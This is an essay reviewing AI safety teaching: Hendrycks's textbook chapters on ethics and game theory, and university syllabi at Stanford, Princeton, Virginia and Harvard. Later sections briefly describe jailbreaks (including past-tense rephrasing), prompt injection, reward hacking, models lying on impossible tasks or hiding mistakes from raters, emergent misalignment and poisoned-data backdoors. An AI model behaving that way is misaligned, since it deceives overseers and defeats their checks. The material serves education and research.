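Each *w* is one person's wellbeing, and γ sets how much priority to give the worse off. At γ = 0 the formula is the utilitarian total. As γ approaches 1 it ranks options as the logarithmic rule does, and as γ grows without limit it becomes maximin. In this example, the best project changes from the park to the education program when γ passes about 0.57. People can use the formula to see how much their disagreement about γ matters, but not to determine which value is right.

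Maximin can give too much power to a "grouch" who always reports being unhappy. The utilitarian total ignores how wellbeing is distributed among people, although it favors giving money to the poor, who usually gain more wellbeing from each dollar.

Hendrycks cites a theorem by John Harsanyi to support the utilitarian total. He says it proves that only a sum is always indifferent when each person is equally happy with either of two options, and always favors a change that helps someone and harms nobody. But the logarithmic rule also meets both conditions when the outcomes are certain. Hendrycks leaves out an important assumption in Harsanyi's proof, that society chooses between risky options by maximizing expected utility, which a prioritarian can reject.

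### Choosing between moral theories

People who can't decide which moral theory is right still have to act. Hendrycks imagines a murderer asking Alex where Alex's friend Jordan is. Alex could lie to save Jordan's life. He has some confidence in each of three theories: utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's wellbeing; deontology, which holds that some actions, such as lying, are wrong whatever their results; and contractarianism, which bases morality on rules people would agree to.

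| | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Contractarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex's confidence in the theory | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Moral value of lying | +500 | −1,000 | +100 |
| Value × confidence | +300 | −300 | +10 |

The simplest method is to follow the theory that seems most likely to be true. Alex would then lie, because lying is acceptable under utilitarianism. But this method ignores how wrong an action would be under the other theories. Someone with 51% confidence in a theory under which an action is slightly better than the alternative would take it, even if it were monstrous under a theory in which they had 49% confidence.

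Another method is to maximize "expected choice-worthiness" by adding up the bottom row. The total is 300 − 300 + 10 = +10, so Alex should lie. But if he moved one percentage point of confidence from utilitarianism to deontology, the total would be 295 − 310 + 10 = −5, and he should tell the truth. Adding the numbers also makes sense only if the three theories measure value on the same scale, which is doubtful. A strict deontologist might say that no amount of good can justify a lie. If Alex gave lying a value of minus infinity under that theory, it would outweigh everything else, however unlikely he thought the theory was.

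The moral parliament, which the 2022 course also taught, avoids this calculation. Alex gives 60 of 100 imaginary delegates to utilitarianism, 30 to deontology and 10 to contractarianism. Under majority rule, the utilitarians would win every time. Hendrycks therefore describes "proportional chances" voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. If 70 delegates voted for lying and 30 for telling the truth, Alex would lie with 70% probability.

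The lottery is meant to make the delegates look for a compromise, such as saying nothing. It sounds absurd at first because it gives Alex a 30% chance of betraying a friend to a murderer. Suppose a lie would certainly save Jordan, the truth would certainly doom him, and silence would save him 80% of the time. The utilitarians should prefer silence, since the lottery gives Jordan only a 70% chance of survival. The deontologists should prefer silence too, because nobody lies. But if silence saved Jordan only 60% of the time, the utilitarians would do better with the lottery, and Alex might have to use it.

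Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could play the delegates, representing either moral theories or groups with a stake in the decision, such as commuters and residents in a dispute over public transport. People could then read a transcript of the debate. He also argues that a parliament would prevent some extreme mistakes. A system that compares millions of possible actions will tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated, much as the winner of an auction has often paid too much. An action that several theories must approve is less likely to be such a mistake.

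That protection depends on the delegates making different mistakes. If they all run on the same underlying model, they may share its errors, just as the layers of protection in the Swiss cheese model can share weaknesses. The result also depends on who chooses the theories and decides how many delegates each one gets.

At the end of the chapter, Hendrycks suggests that AI should maximize a prioritarian measure of welfare, based on happiness or objective goods, though he calls this speculative. The suggestion conflicts with the case for a moral parliament, since a system that maximizes one measure is the kind of overconfident system he has just warned about.

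### How game theory and governance connect ethics with catastrophe

Chapter 7 explains how people with reasonable aims can together produce a result that none of them wants. One example is a forest of redwoods 350 feet tall. If every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get as much sunlight as before and use less energy to grow, but a single short tree would be in the shade.

The main model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table below uses the textbook's payoffs, which are years in prison, but replaces the prisoners with two AI companies, each of which can finish its safety tests or release a product now. Company A's payoff comes first in each pair.

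| | B finishes testing | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes testing** | −1, −1 | −8, 0 |
| **A releases now** | 0, −8 | −3, −3 |

A does better by releasing now whether B finishes testing (0 instead of −1) or also releases now (−3 instead of −8). The same is true for B, so both release now and get −3, although both would have preferred the −1 they would get if both finished testing.

A regulator could change this by penalizing early release. With a penalty of 3 points, a company whose rival finishes testing gets −1 for testing and −3 for releasing early, so it does better to test too. If the rival releases early, the company gets −8 for testing and −6 for releasing, so it does better to release. The penalty makes the game the stag hunt from the 2022 course, in which each side cooperates only if it trusts the other to cooperate. With a penalty of more than 5 points, a company would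 do better to finish testing whatever its rival did.

Companies also meet repeatedly, which can help them cooperate. In tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran, a program called Tit-for-tat often won by cooperating first and then copying its opponent's last move. But cooperation can break down if both sides know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. A company that expected the race to end with one decisive invention might reason the same way.

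Hendrycks also describes a model in which the prize goes to whichever company accepts the most risk. With two equal competitors, each will accept up to a 33% chance of catastrophe. One way to get this figure is to suppose that each has an even chance of winning a prize worth *X*, and that a catastrophe would cost it the same amount. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the company breaks even when

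(1 − p) × X/2 − p × X = 0

which gives *p* = 1/3. The result depends heavily on the assumption that losing the race is nearly as bad as dying. If the company considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as the prize is good, it will accept a risk of only about 5%. The model is useful for showing that competition can make a large risk look acceptable, but 33% isn't a forecast.

Hendrycks returns to ethics when discussing conflict. He treats inequality as a cause of violence and argues that people would still compete for status if AI made everyone rich. Misinformation makes war more likely, because countries that misjudge each other's strength may reject a deal that both should accept. These are plausible ways for present harms to contribute to a catastrophe, though much of the evidence on inequality concerns ordinary crime, which is very different from a war over AI.

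Chapter 8 covers possible remedies. Companies can use legal structures and internal oversight, for example. Governments can use safety standards, liability, taxes and public ownership, and countries can make agreements with each other. One section is about controlling computing power, which is a convenient target because AI developers need chips, which are physical objects that officials can count and keep from particular buyers.

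The chapter also discusses who should have access to powerful AI. Wide access makes misuse by individuals easier, but restricting it gives a few companies or governments more power over everyone else. This tradeoff is as much a question of justice as of safety, and is probably the book's best example of a topic that ethics and safety courses could share.

### How much space present harms get

Chapter 6 takes up 79 of the main text's roughly 495 pages (16%), and the section on fairness takes up about 11 (2%). The ethics section of Russell and Norvig's much longer textbook also makes up about 2% of its main text, but that section covers many subjects besides fairness.

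In the introduction, Hendrycks says the book leaves out many present harms, including misinformation, privacy breaches, reduced social connection and environmental damage. Most of the harms in the table below appear in the book, but usually as examples of something else.

| Harm | Pages | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and unfairness | 292–303 | A section of its own |
| Lost jobs and low wages | 308, 311–313 | A side effect of AI and a possible cause of inequality |
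| Misinformation | 423–426 | A cause of war |
| Surveillance | 306 | Companies' use of personal data to influence customers |
| Copyright | 286–287, 290 | Uncertainty over who owns what AI produces |
| Privacy | 329 | A phone app's location settings, as an example of a confusing choice |
| Environmental damage | 308 | A few sentences on emissions |
| Treatment of data workers | 296, 330 | People who label data or rate answers, as a source of errors |

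The table omits chapter 1's coverage of persuasive AI, mass unemployment and totalitarian governments, and chapter 8's discussion of automation and wages. But the book's index has no entry for privacy, surveillance, copyright, labor or data workers. Chapter 6 discusses who owns an AI-generated picture but not whether artists agreed to let a company train on their work. It also covers possible bias among the people who label data, without discussing what they earn.

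By contrast, the book spends about four pages on digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated brains that might be conscious. Half of that concerns the possibility that an AI system could torture simulated people to blackmail someone. Page counts are a crude measure, but a student could learn more from this book about the suffering of digital minds, which may never exist, than about the working conditions of people who help build AI today.

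### Is the omission reasonable?

Hendrycks explains the choice by saying that other authors already cover many present harms well, and that advanced AI poses new, large and sometimes irreversible threats for which societies are unprepared. These are good reasons for one book to specialize, but they are less convincing for a course that uses only this book, and the publisher recommends it for courses on AI ethics as well as safety. The introduction cites two other works on the harms the book leaves out, but the reading list for chapter 6, which includes a book on fairness, has none specifically on privacy, misinformation or the environment.

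The endorsements at the front of the textbook suggest that its admirers see it mainly as a book about risk. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, calls it the most comprehensive exposition of the case that AI raises catastrophic risks, and recommends it even to people who disagree with some of the arguments. Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger praise its treatment of safety, coordination and risk. None of the three mentions fairness or ethics. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so they are weak evidence of quality, but these fairly describe the book's emphasis.

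Some philosophers object to separating AI safety from work on other harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that research should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI. Work on bias, privacy and economic harm would then belong to the field as much as work on terrorism or rogue AI. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice often treat research on bias or privacy as marginal.

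The definition matters because the boundaries of a field influence what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments consult as experts. Students learn those boundaries partly from textbooks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study social harms to work more closely with those who study catastrophic harms, and want both groups to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

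Their argument is a good reason not to exclude privacy just because it traditionally belongs to another field, but it doesn't show that every harm deserves equal space. They want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, and Hendrycks could reply that he has done so, since catastrophes would be worse and fewer people work on them. He could accept their definition of AI safety and still write much the same book.

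A stronger objection is that the book should explain more present harms because, as Hendrycks himself says in the chapter on safety engineering, they can make existential risks worse. Privacy is a good example. He warns about highly persuasive AI, and a system that has someone's personal data will probably be better at persuading them.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, raise more practical concerns about treating AI safety as mainly a matter of existential risk. Doing so could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures in general. The textbook is more likely than the 2022 course to provoke this resistance because it opens with catastrophe.

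To find out what safety researchers work on, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. They selected 383 of the nearly 2,800 results and sorted these by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and unusual data, and the next largest with a lack of monitoring. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior, such as an agent resisting correction or modifying its own code.

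The review is good evidence that AI safety includes a lot of ordinary engineering. It is weaker evidence about how much of the field concerns existential risk, because it left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of that work appears. The search ended in November 2023, so it misses later research. The review provides little support for including social harms, because the search would have found a paper on privacy or discrimination only if the paper also used one of the search words, and none of the eight risk types is specifically about either subject.

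By this standard, the textbook does fairly well. It has long sections on robustness, monitoring and safety engineering, and the review includes Hendrycks and Gimpel's simple anomaly detector as one of its two examples of influential work on noise and unusual data. The two papers also differ on engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want AI safety to build on the traditions that made aircraft and medicines safer, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that treating it as a branch of safety engineering conflicts with their broader definition. The textbook suggests a way to combine these views by using engineering for accidents, and economics and philosophy for other problems.

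Teachers could fill some of the gaps with concepts from chapter 6. An efficient market requires that no buyer be big enough to force prices down, and students could investigate whether any of the companies that pay people to label data are that big. Privacy fits the chapter's discussion of externalities, which are costs that fall on outsiders. Hendrycks's example is a chili sauce factory in California whose neighbors complained that the fumes irritated their eyes and lungs. Similarly, a person who gives an app access to their contacts exposes information about friends who never agreed to it.

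## University syllabi joining fairness, robustness and future risks, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, several university instructors built their own courses from research papers and book chapters and divided the time very differently from the 2024 textbook. Max Lamparth, a postdoctoral researcher, created CS120, Introduction to AI Safety, and Stanford (2024) published its full schedule. Eleni Angelou, a philosophy teacher at Queens College in New York, described a course for students new to AI in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023). *COS 598A* (Henderson, 2025) describes an advanced seminar on AI safety and alignment at Princeton. Ferdinando Fioretto taught a graduate seminar on privacy, fairness and robustness at the University of Virginia in spring 2025.

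The courses start with different topics. After their introductory classes, CS120 turns to human preferences and Henderson's seminar turns to attacks on language models. Fioretto's students had one class on safety and alignment, then started on privacy. Angelou's students spent three weeks on what AI is before reading about human extinction.

| Subject | CS120, 2024 | CS120, 2025 | Philosophy, 2023 | Princeton, 2025 | Virginia, 2025 |
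|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction and background | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness, privacy and other ethics | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½ | 16 |
| Robustness and attacks | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Alignment and oversight | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2½ | 1 |
| Inspecting and testing models | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Governance, law and economics | 1 | ½ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Advanced AI and catastrophic risk | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
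| Other or unannounced | 5 | 3½ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total sessions** | 19 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 25 |

The counts are based on the titles in each schedule, and a session on two subjects counts as half for each. They leave out two optional project sessions at Stanford in 2025. The numbers are better for comparing subjects within a course than for comparing courses, because the philosophy column counts weeks and Henderson's seminar met for nearly three hours at a time. Titles also don't always show what a session covered. For example, a lecture on training data, which the table counts under "other", may have been largely about bias.

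Only CS120 had at least one session on each of ethics, robustness and advanced AI, and in 2024 it had exactly one on each.

### Preferences first, oversight last

The overview of CS120 covers fairness and the limits of data, then attacks on models, then future risks. An optional class in the first week reviewed machine learning. The next three classes were about alignment, mainly how developers turn people's preferences into a reward for training a model. The usual method, learning from comparisons, resembles the one in the ML Safety course's machine ethics lecture.

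The next lectures covered data, attacks and present-day safety needs. The middle of the course was mostly about testing models and looking inside them, with guest speakers on ethics and on decisions in safety-critical systems. Later classes covered governance, the habit of treating AI as human, and whether an intelligent system would want anything.

The last class, on December 5, covered scalable oversight, which addresses the problem that people can reward good work only if they can recognize it. Most people can choose the better of two short summaries, but few can do the same for two 10,000-line programs. If they reward whichever program looks better, the model may learn to make its mistakes hard to see, much as the simulated claw in the 2024 textbook learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. In one line of research, a weaker model stands in for the human supervisor. Researchers train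 a stronger model on the weaker one's answers, including the mistakes, and check whether the stronger model becomes more accurate than the weaker one.

Teaching oversight after ordinary feedback makes sense, since students need to know how a method works before they can see why it might stop working. But the last class of a term is a poor time to teach an important topic. Lamparth reduced the later quizzes to leave time for the final project, so students probably did less graded work on oversight than on preferences.

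Students read mainly technical research papers, which are easier to replace than textbook chapters when the field changes, and took a quiz each week. The project counted for a third of the grade and two peer reviews for a tenth. For the project, students could run experiments, review the literature or write policy recommendations, which let people with different backgrounds take the course. But the course had no programming assignments like those in the ML Safety course, so a student could write a literature review and pass without ever attacking a model or examining its internals.

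Fairness appears in the overview but not in any lecture title. It is most likely covered in the lecture on data, given cases like Amazon's hiring model. Jared Moore's guest lecture on ethics was about aligning a model with several values at once. That is a good way to connect ethics with alignment, but one or two classes leave little time to work through competing measures of fairness.

The syllabus also includes an unusual note in which the teaching staff point out that white men in rich countries wrote much of the literature on existential risk, and that the course deliberately includes a broader range of scholars. They encourage students to consider how authors' social, economic and political positions affect their views. This is reasonable to ask about people who decide which threats matter most, although an author's position doesn't show whether their arguments are right.

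### How CS120 changed

The schedule from Stanford (2025) keeps the same opening but drops the separate session on ethics and the lecture on treating AI as human. It has one lecture on interpretability instead of two, and governance shares a class with evaluation. It adds a second session on attacks, given by Nicholas Carlini, a coauthor of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* who by then worked at Anthropic.

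Two people from OpenAI gave a new guest lecture on AI and mental health, an area of present harm that had become much more prominent as more people confided in chatbots. Lamparth also began using newspaper articles as sources because AI was changing so quickly.

Another new guest, Martin Castillo-Quintana of the University of Chicago, taught social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It matters for alignment because developers usually train a model on choices from many people who disagree. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C:

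- Person 1: A, then B, then C
- Person 2: B, then C, then A
- Person 3: C, then A, then B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Someone has to decide which majority to overrule, and better engineering can't remove that choice, just as it can't for the conflicting fairness measures in the COMPAS case.

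Scalable oversight moved to November 18, which gave students more chance to use it in their projects, due 17 days later. The lecture on whether an intelligent system would want anything, the closest the course came to a lecture on catastrophe, became a recording with optional attendance.

CS120 has continued without its first instructor. Stanford's *Social Dynamics of Data and Information (SDDI)*, a list of courses for one of its degree programs, lists Z. Robertson as the instructor for autumn 2026.

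Lamparth also taught two related courses. SERI's *Courses*, from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, describes a spring class, also called Introduction to AI Safety, that covered alignment, ethics and governance and required no knowledge of machine learning. In winter 2025, Lamparth and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science, taught a course on AI governance that moved from companies to countries to the whole world. Stanford's published schedule for this course includes several subjects that the 2024 textbook mostly omits. One class covered whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, with the dispute between OpenAI and *The New York Times* as the example. Another was about models that reflect Western values and neglect other people's. Arguments for and against existential risk came only in the final week.

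Splitting the subject this way gave each part more time, but a student who took only one of the courses would get a partial view.

### Starting with the stakes

Angelou's 2023 course, "Philosophy and the Challenge of the Future", was open to students of any subject. Angelou assumed they would know nothing about AI, might know little philosophy and might never have heard of effective altruism. The course combined philosophy, AI safety, and science, technology and society (STS), which studies how technology and society shape each other. Angelou had trained in all three and wanted an alternative to the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, the successor to AGI Safety Fundamentals. Angelou still planned to recommend that curriculum toward the end of the semester, in the hope that some students would go into safety research.

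The first three weeks covered what AI is, how neural networks learn and what current models could do. Weeks four to seven were about AI and the future of humanity, including existential risk, superintelligence, and cooperation between people and machines. In weeks eight and nine, students read about how a system might learn human values and about the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Weeks ten and eleven covered runaway growth in machine intelligence and whether AI could be conscious. The next two weeks were about the ethics of risky technologies and what people owe to future generations. The last two weeks covered technical alignment and governance, one week each.

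This order suits beginners, who learn why the subject might matter before they study any technical work, but it leaves very little time for that work. The technical week had only one required reading, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which includes a section on how models behave when conditions change. Robustness had no week of its own. Week five covered discrimination and misinformation through a paper on the risks of language models, alongside readings on loss of control and on Perrow's normal accidents. STS had less space than the other two fields. It appears most clearly in a chapter on risk and responsibility from Sheila Jasanoff's *The Ethics of Invention*.

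Commenters on Angelou's post mostly worried about balance. One observed that almost all the required reading came from people close to effective altruism or LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. The commenter wanted students to be able to distinguish undisputed facts from views that the instructor held firmly but that colleagues might consider crazy. Another suggested adding articles by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who rejects the predictions of catastrophe. Others thought that LeCun's arguments were poor and that Angelou should pick criticisms for their quality, not the critic's fame. One of them thought the best objection was that even a superintelligent system might not find enough leverage in the world to become much more powerful than people.

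The complaint about balance seems fair. The course made Bostrom required reading in four of its 15 weeks and set aside no week for the case against AI risk. ML Safety Scholars had the same gap a year earlier. Choosing criticisms by quality sounds right, but an instructor who finds the arguments for catastrophe convincing will tend to judge most criticisms of them as weak. Students could do some of the judging themselves if they read LeCun and Bostrom in the same week.

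Angelou repeated the course, and *Phil 122* (Angelou, 2024) describes a version about making AI safe to deploy and aligned with human values. *Failure modes of teaching AI safety*, apparently written by the same instructor before a fourth round of teaching, warns that students may come to see alignment as a lost cause. It suggests emphasizing the work people are already doing on alignment and governance. In the 2023 schedule, most of that work came in the last two weeks, after students had spent much of the semester on the problem.

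### From altered images to jailbreaks

Princeton offered its first seminar titled "AI Safety & Alignment", COS 597Q, in fall 2023. Elad Hazan's *Teaching* page lists its subjects as AI risks, alignment methods, interpretability and game theory. Henderson's spring 2025 seminar had the same title but covered a wider range of subjects, including two weeks on law and economics.

Its first full topic was robustness, which the ML Safety course had taught mainly with images. All nine papers Henderson suggested for that week are about language models, and many concern jailbreaks. One tests whether a model that refuses a harmful request will still refuse it in the past tense, for example when a user asks how people used to make a weapon.

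The governance course at Stanford taught two explanations for such failures. In one, a model's training to be helpful competes with its training to be safe. In the other, the safety training doesn't generalize as widely as the model's abilities. Failures on past-tense questions are an example of the second, because a model can understand a question about the past even if its safety training contained only present-tense requests.

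A guest lecture by Boaz Barak, the Harvard computer scientist who endorsed the 2024 textbook, treated robustness and alignment as one problem. Barak described "deliberative alignment", in which developers teach a model the text of its safety rules and train it to recall and reason about them before it answers. According to Barak's abstract, the method made models both harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. A cruder safeguard can usually reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other. Barak also reported that models resisted attacks better when they had more computing power to reason before answering, whereas more computing power during initial training had not had this effect.

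The second half of the same meeting covered the settings in which people use AI, and was the closest the seminar came to traditional AI ethics. The suggested papers covered a program that helps officials screen reports of child abuse, the risk that language models would escalate a military crisis, and false answers from legal research tools. In each case, a person has to decide how far to trust a model when a mistake could ruin or end someone's life. Three weeks later, the seminar still had not held a class on how to measure fairness, so a student who didn't choose the child abuse paper might never have compared error rates between groups.

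Catastrophic risk was also scattered through the readings. In the week on liability and concentrated power, for example, one suggested paper proposes reducing this risk through tort law, under which victims sue for damages. The moral hazard problem from the 2024 textbook applies here too, since no company could pay the damages from a large enough disaster.

The seminar was especially good at teaching students to argue about evidence. Debates counted for 35% of the grade, and most weeks had two, each usually about a single paper. One student summarized the paper in at most eight minutes, two defended it and two criticized it. Henderson required precise criticism, so a student who found the experiments unconvincing had to say which ones were missing. The audience scored the paper before and after the debate, using a scale like those at academic conferences.

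The scores showed whether a debate had changed people's minds, but not whether it had made their views more accurate. Students also chose papers from a long list, so they learned about a few topics in detail and less about the rest. Half of the grade came from a team project, for which students first wrote a short grant proposal.

### Fairness and privacy in depth

Fioretto's seminar had the opposite emphasis. After the opening classes, students led six sessions each on fairness (22 assigned papers), safety (28) and privacy (22), followed by two on evaluation. "Safety" here meant robustness, and its sessions covered changes in data, poisoned training data, adversarial attacks (two sessions), jailbreaks, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

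Seven groups of students took turns summarizing the papers, presenting them and leading the discussion. Four presented on all three main subjects, so most students had to do detailed work on both ethics and robustness, which none of the other schedules guaranteed.

The long treatment also left room for conflicts between the subjects. One session was about privacy and fairness together, and its readings included a 2021 paper by Tran and colleagues on how private training affects different groups. The formal definition of differential privacy helps to explain the problem. An algorithm *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set of results *S*,

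P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Suppose ε is 0.1 and a result has a 10% chance of occurring without Maria's record in the data. With her record, the chance is at most 0.10 × e^0.1, or about 11%. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether Maria was in the data.

To train a neural network with a slightly weaker form of this guarantee, an engineer limits how much any one example can change the model. At each step, the engineer shortens every gradient *g* that is longer than a limit *C*, then adds random noise:

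g → g × min(1, C / length of g)

Suppose that *C* is 1 and that the model already does well on a large group of people, whose gradients have a length of about 1. It does badly on a small group, whose gradients have a length of about 4 because the model has more to correct. The large group's gradients stay the same, while the small group's lose three-quarters of their length. The model then learns less from the small group, and the noise can obscure more of what remains because the group has fewer people. Protecting everyone's privacy equally may therefore make the model less fair, which a student who took separate courses on privacy and fairness could easily miss.

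This depth left the seminar no room for a session on catastrophic risk. The first class, on safety and alignment, may have mentioned it, but nothing later in the schedule covers it. The seminar also required a good background in machine learning, statistics and optimization, which excluded most students in a class like Angelou's. In 2024, Fioretto had a student group present on unlearning in language models, one of the 2024 textbook's defenses against misuse, but in 2025 unlearning was only an extra topic without a date.

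Other technical courses combined similar subjects and added alignment. *Responsible AI (CS 4390/5390)* (2024) lists privacy, robustness, fairness and the risks of large general-purpose models, with the alignment problem at the end. *CSCI 6962/4180 Trustworthy Machine Learning, Fall 2025* (2025), a seminar at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, treats alignment, like fairness, robustness and privacy, as a quality that a trustworthy model needs besides accuracy. This makes alignment easier to fit into an ordinary computer science course. It also separates alignment techniques from the fear of losing control of AI, which is why many researchers began working on them.

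A newer class at Virginia is broader and less technical. David Evans planned it for spring 2026 to cover AI's effects on humanity, both accidental harms and deliberate abuse. Students needed a course in data structures but no experience with machine learning, and the readings could include legal documents, philosophy and opinionated blog posts. The expected topics were fairness, privacy, copyright, robustness, safety, economic disruption and the loss of culture. The 2024 textbook mentions several of these harms only in passing.

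Evans applied two of the topics, fairness and robustness, to the grading policy: more deserving students should get higher grades, and small random changes shouldn't matter much. The preliminary syllabus doesn't mention catastrophic risk, though it could come up under safety. A team project on a topic of the students' choice counted for 40% of the grade, so a team could have spent the semester on catastrophic risk.

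## Harvard's AI safety seminar, 2025

Boaz Barak, who gave the guest lecture on deliberative alignment at Princeton, taught CS 2881R, AI Safety, at Harvard in fall 2025. The graduate seminar met for nearly three hours every Thursday. Like Henderson's seminar, it was mainly about current language models, but its students spent less time debating papers and more time trying to reproduce them.

Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), published on Windows on Theory, gives the course two themes, measurement and scale. Barak argues that AI researchers can usually improve whatever they can measure, but that safety is hard to measure because it can depend on worst cases and on behavior, such as "cheating", that is hard to define. He also wants students to ask whether each danger and each remedy will get better or worse as models grow.

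The announcement includes a chart of predictions for the next decade, with numbers from OpenAI's o3 model. The numbers aren't very reliable, since the catastrophe scenario combines up to seven billion deaths with only a 30% fall in economic output. But the list of scenarios is useful because it includes mass unemployment, digital authoritarianism and rule by a small rich elite alongside loss of control.

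### From training to military uses

The syllabus, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), has 13 sessions and names ten guest speakers.

| Date | Session | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| Sept. 4 | Introduction | |
| Sept. 11 | Training language models | |
| Sept. 18 | Robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injection, security | Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr (Anthropic) |
| Sept. 25 | Model specifications | |
| Oct. 2 | Content policies | Ziad Reslan (OpenAI) |
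| Oct. 9 | Recursive self-improvement | |
| Oct. 16 | Capabilities and safety | |
| Oct. 23 | Scheming, reward hacking, deception | Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research) |
| Oct. 30 | Economic effects | Ronnie Chatterji (OpenAI) |
| Nov. 6 | Interpretability | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Jack Lindsey (Anthropic), Bowen Baker, Leo Gao (OpenAI) |
| Nov. 13 | Emotional reliance and persuasion | |
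| Nov. 20 | Military and surveillance uses | |
| Dec. 4 | Possible futures, student projects | |

Many sessions came with a suggested experiment for a group of students to run and present. The September 11 experiment shows how reinforcement learning works on a small scale. Students start each prompt with "You are X", where X is one of 10,000 notable people, and try to find the names that most improve a model's test scores. Each name has a number *P*, and the softmax function turns these numbers into the probability of picking each name.

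Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only three names, each with *P* = 0 and so a one-in-three chance. The program picks Ada Lovelace, and the model scores 0.8 instead of its usual 0.5. In a simple version of the method, each name's *P* then changes by

(score − usual score) × (1 if picked, otherwise 0, minus the name's chance)

Lovelace's number rises by 0.3 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.2, and the other two each fall by 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. The chance of picking Lovelace next time rises from 33% to 40%.

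Developers use similar methods to make a language model's better answers more likely. One topic of the October 23 session was proxy gaming in this kind of training, usually called reward hacking. A suggested experiment in the syllabus is to give a model an impossible task and see whether it lies. This is a good test because the model can answer honestly by saying that it can't do the task. However, a lie under this kind of pressure is much weaker evidence of "scheming", in which a model hides a goal of its own.

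The security session compared attacks on language models with older attacks on software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form, and a badly written website runs them. Programmers can mostly prevent this by keeping commands separate from data. Prompt injection is harder to prevent because a language model reads its instructions and other people's text together. In the suggested experiment, one team collected successful jailbreaks and another checked whether, as Barak had reported at Princeton, a model resisted them better when it reasoned for longer.

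The September 25 class was about model specifications, documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Barak (2025) wrote the next day in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that students had drafted their own specifications in groups. The exercise ran so long that he postponed that week's experiment. He also moved the material on catastrophic risks to October 16. A week earlier, the class on recursive self-improvement covered what would happen if AI took over the research that produces better AI. Its readings included forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" and a case against one.

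### Getting in by reproducing a result

To apply, students had to complete "Homework Zero" by August 4, a month before the first class. They reproduced a version of an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated areas too. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave people. Edward Turner and colleagues, whose work the homework followed, produced the effect in much smaller models with data such as bad medical advice.

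To reproduce this kind of result, a student trains a small model on the harmful examples, asks it unrelated questions, has another model grade the answers, and compares the grades with the original model's. The student must also check that the answers still make sense, because the extra training could have broken the model. Barak offered to repay up to $40 in computing costs.

Roy Rinberg, the head of the course's four teaching assistants, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people filled out an interest form and about 70 took the course. The staff chose the students by homework score, interest and background. About half were experienced undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students.

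### The replication and the final project

For the midterm assignment, groups had to reproduce one of five suggested papers with a small change, such as a different model, different data or differently worded prompts.

For the final project, most students worked in groups of two to four. They could extend a replication or try something more open-ended. For open-ended projects, the staff expected a literature review, a careful plan for evaluating the results and an explanation of how the work could make AI safer. Each group wrote a one-page proposal and met with a teaching assistant for about half an hour. In early December, each group submitted a paper of five to ten pages in the style of a machine learning conference, and a week later they presented a poster. Barak reimbursed up to about $500 per project, though most groups spent much less.

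Rinberg counted about 23 projects, but the public list, Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), has 19. One group investigated backdoors, which the 2022 ML Safety course had taught with image classifiers. It trained 175 copies of a small language model with different amounts of poisoned data. The backdoor worked half the time when 3.6% of the data was poisoned. Near that threshold, the same data produced a backdoor in some training runs but not in others, so a researcher who trained only one model could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

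Another group repeated an Anthropic experiment on "introspection", in which researchers add the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and test whether the model can detect it. A small open model detected and named the concept 20% of the time, but the result depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The model was much better at judging the strength of the added pattern, with up to 70% accuracy.

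Students who repeat a paper's experiment, rather than only hearing about it in a lecture, have to find out how far the finding holds. Rinberg thinks this is a useful role for universities, because many AI safety papers report that a method worked but include little about when it fails. A failed replication can be hard to interpret. The students may have made a mistake, or a result that breaks down in their small model may still hold in the much larger one that the original researchers used.

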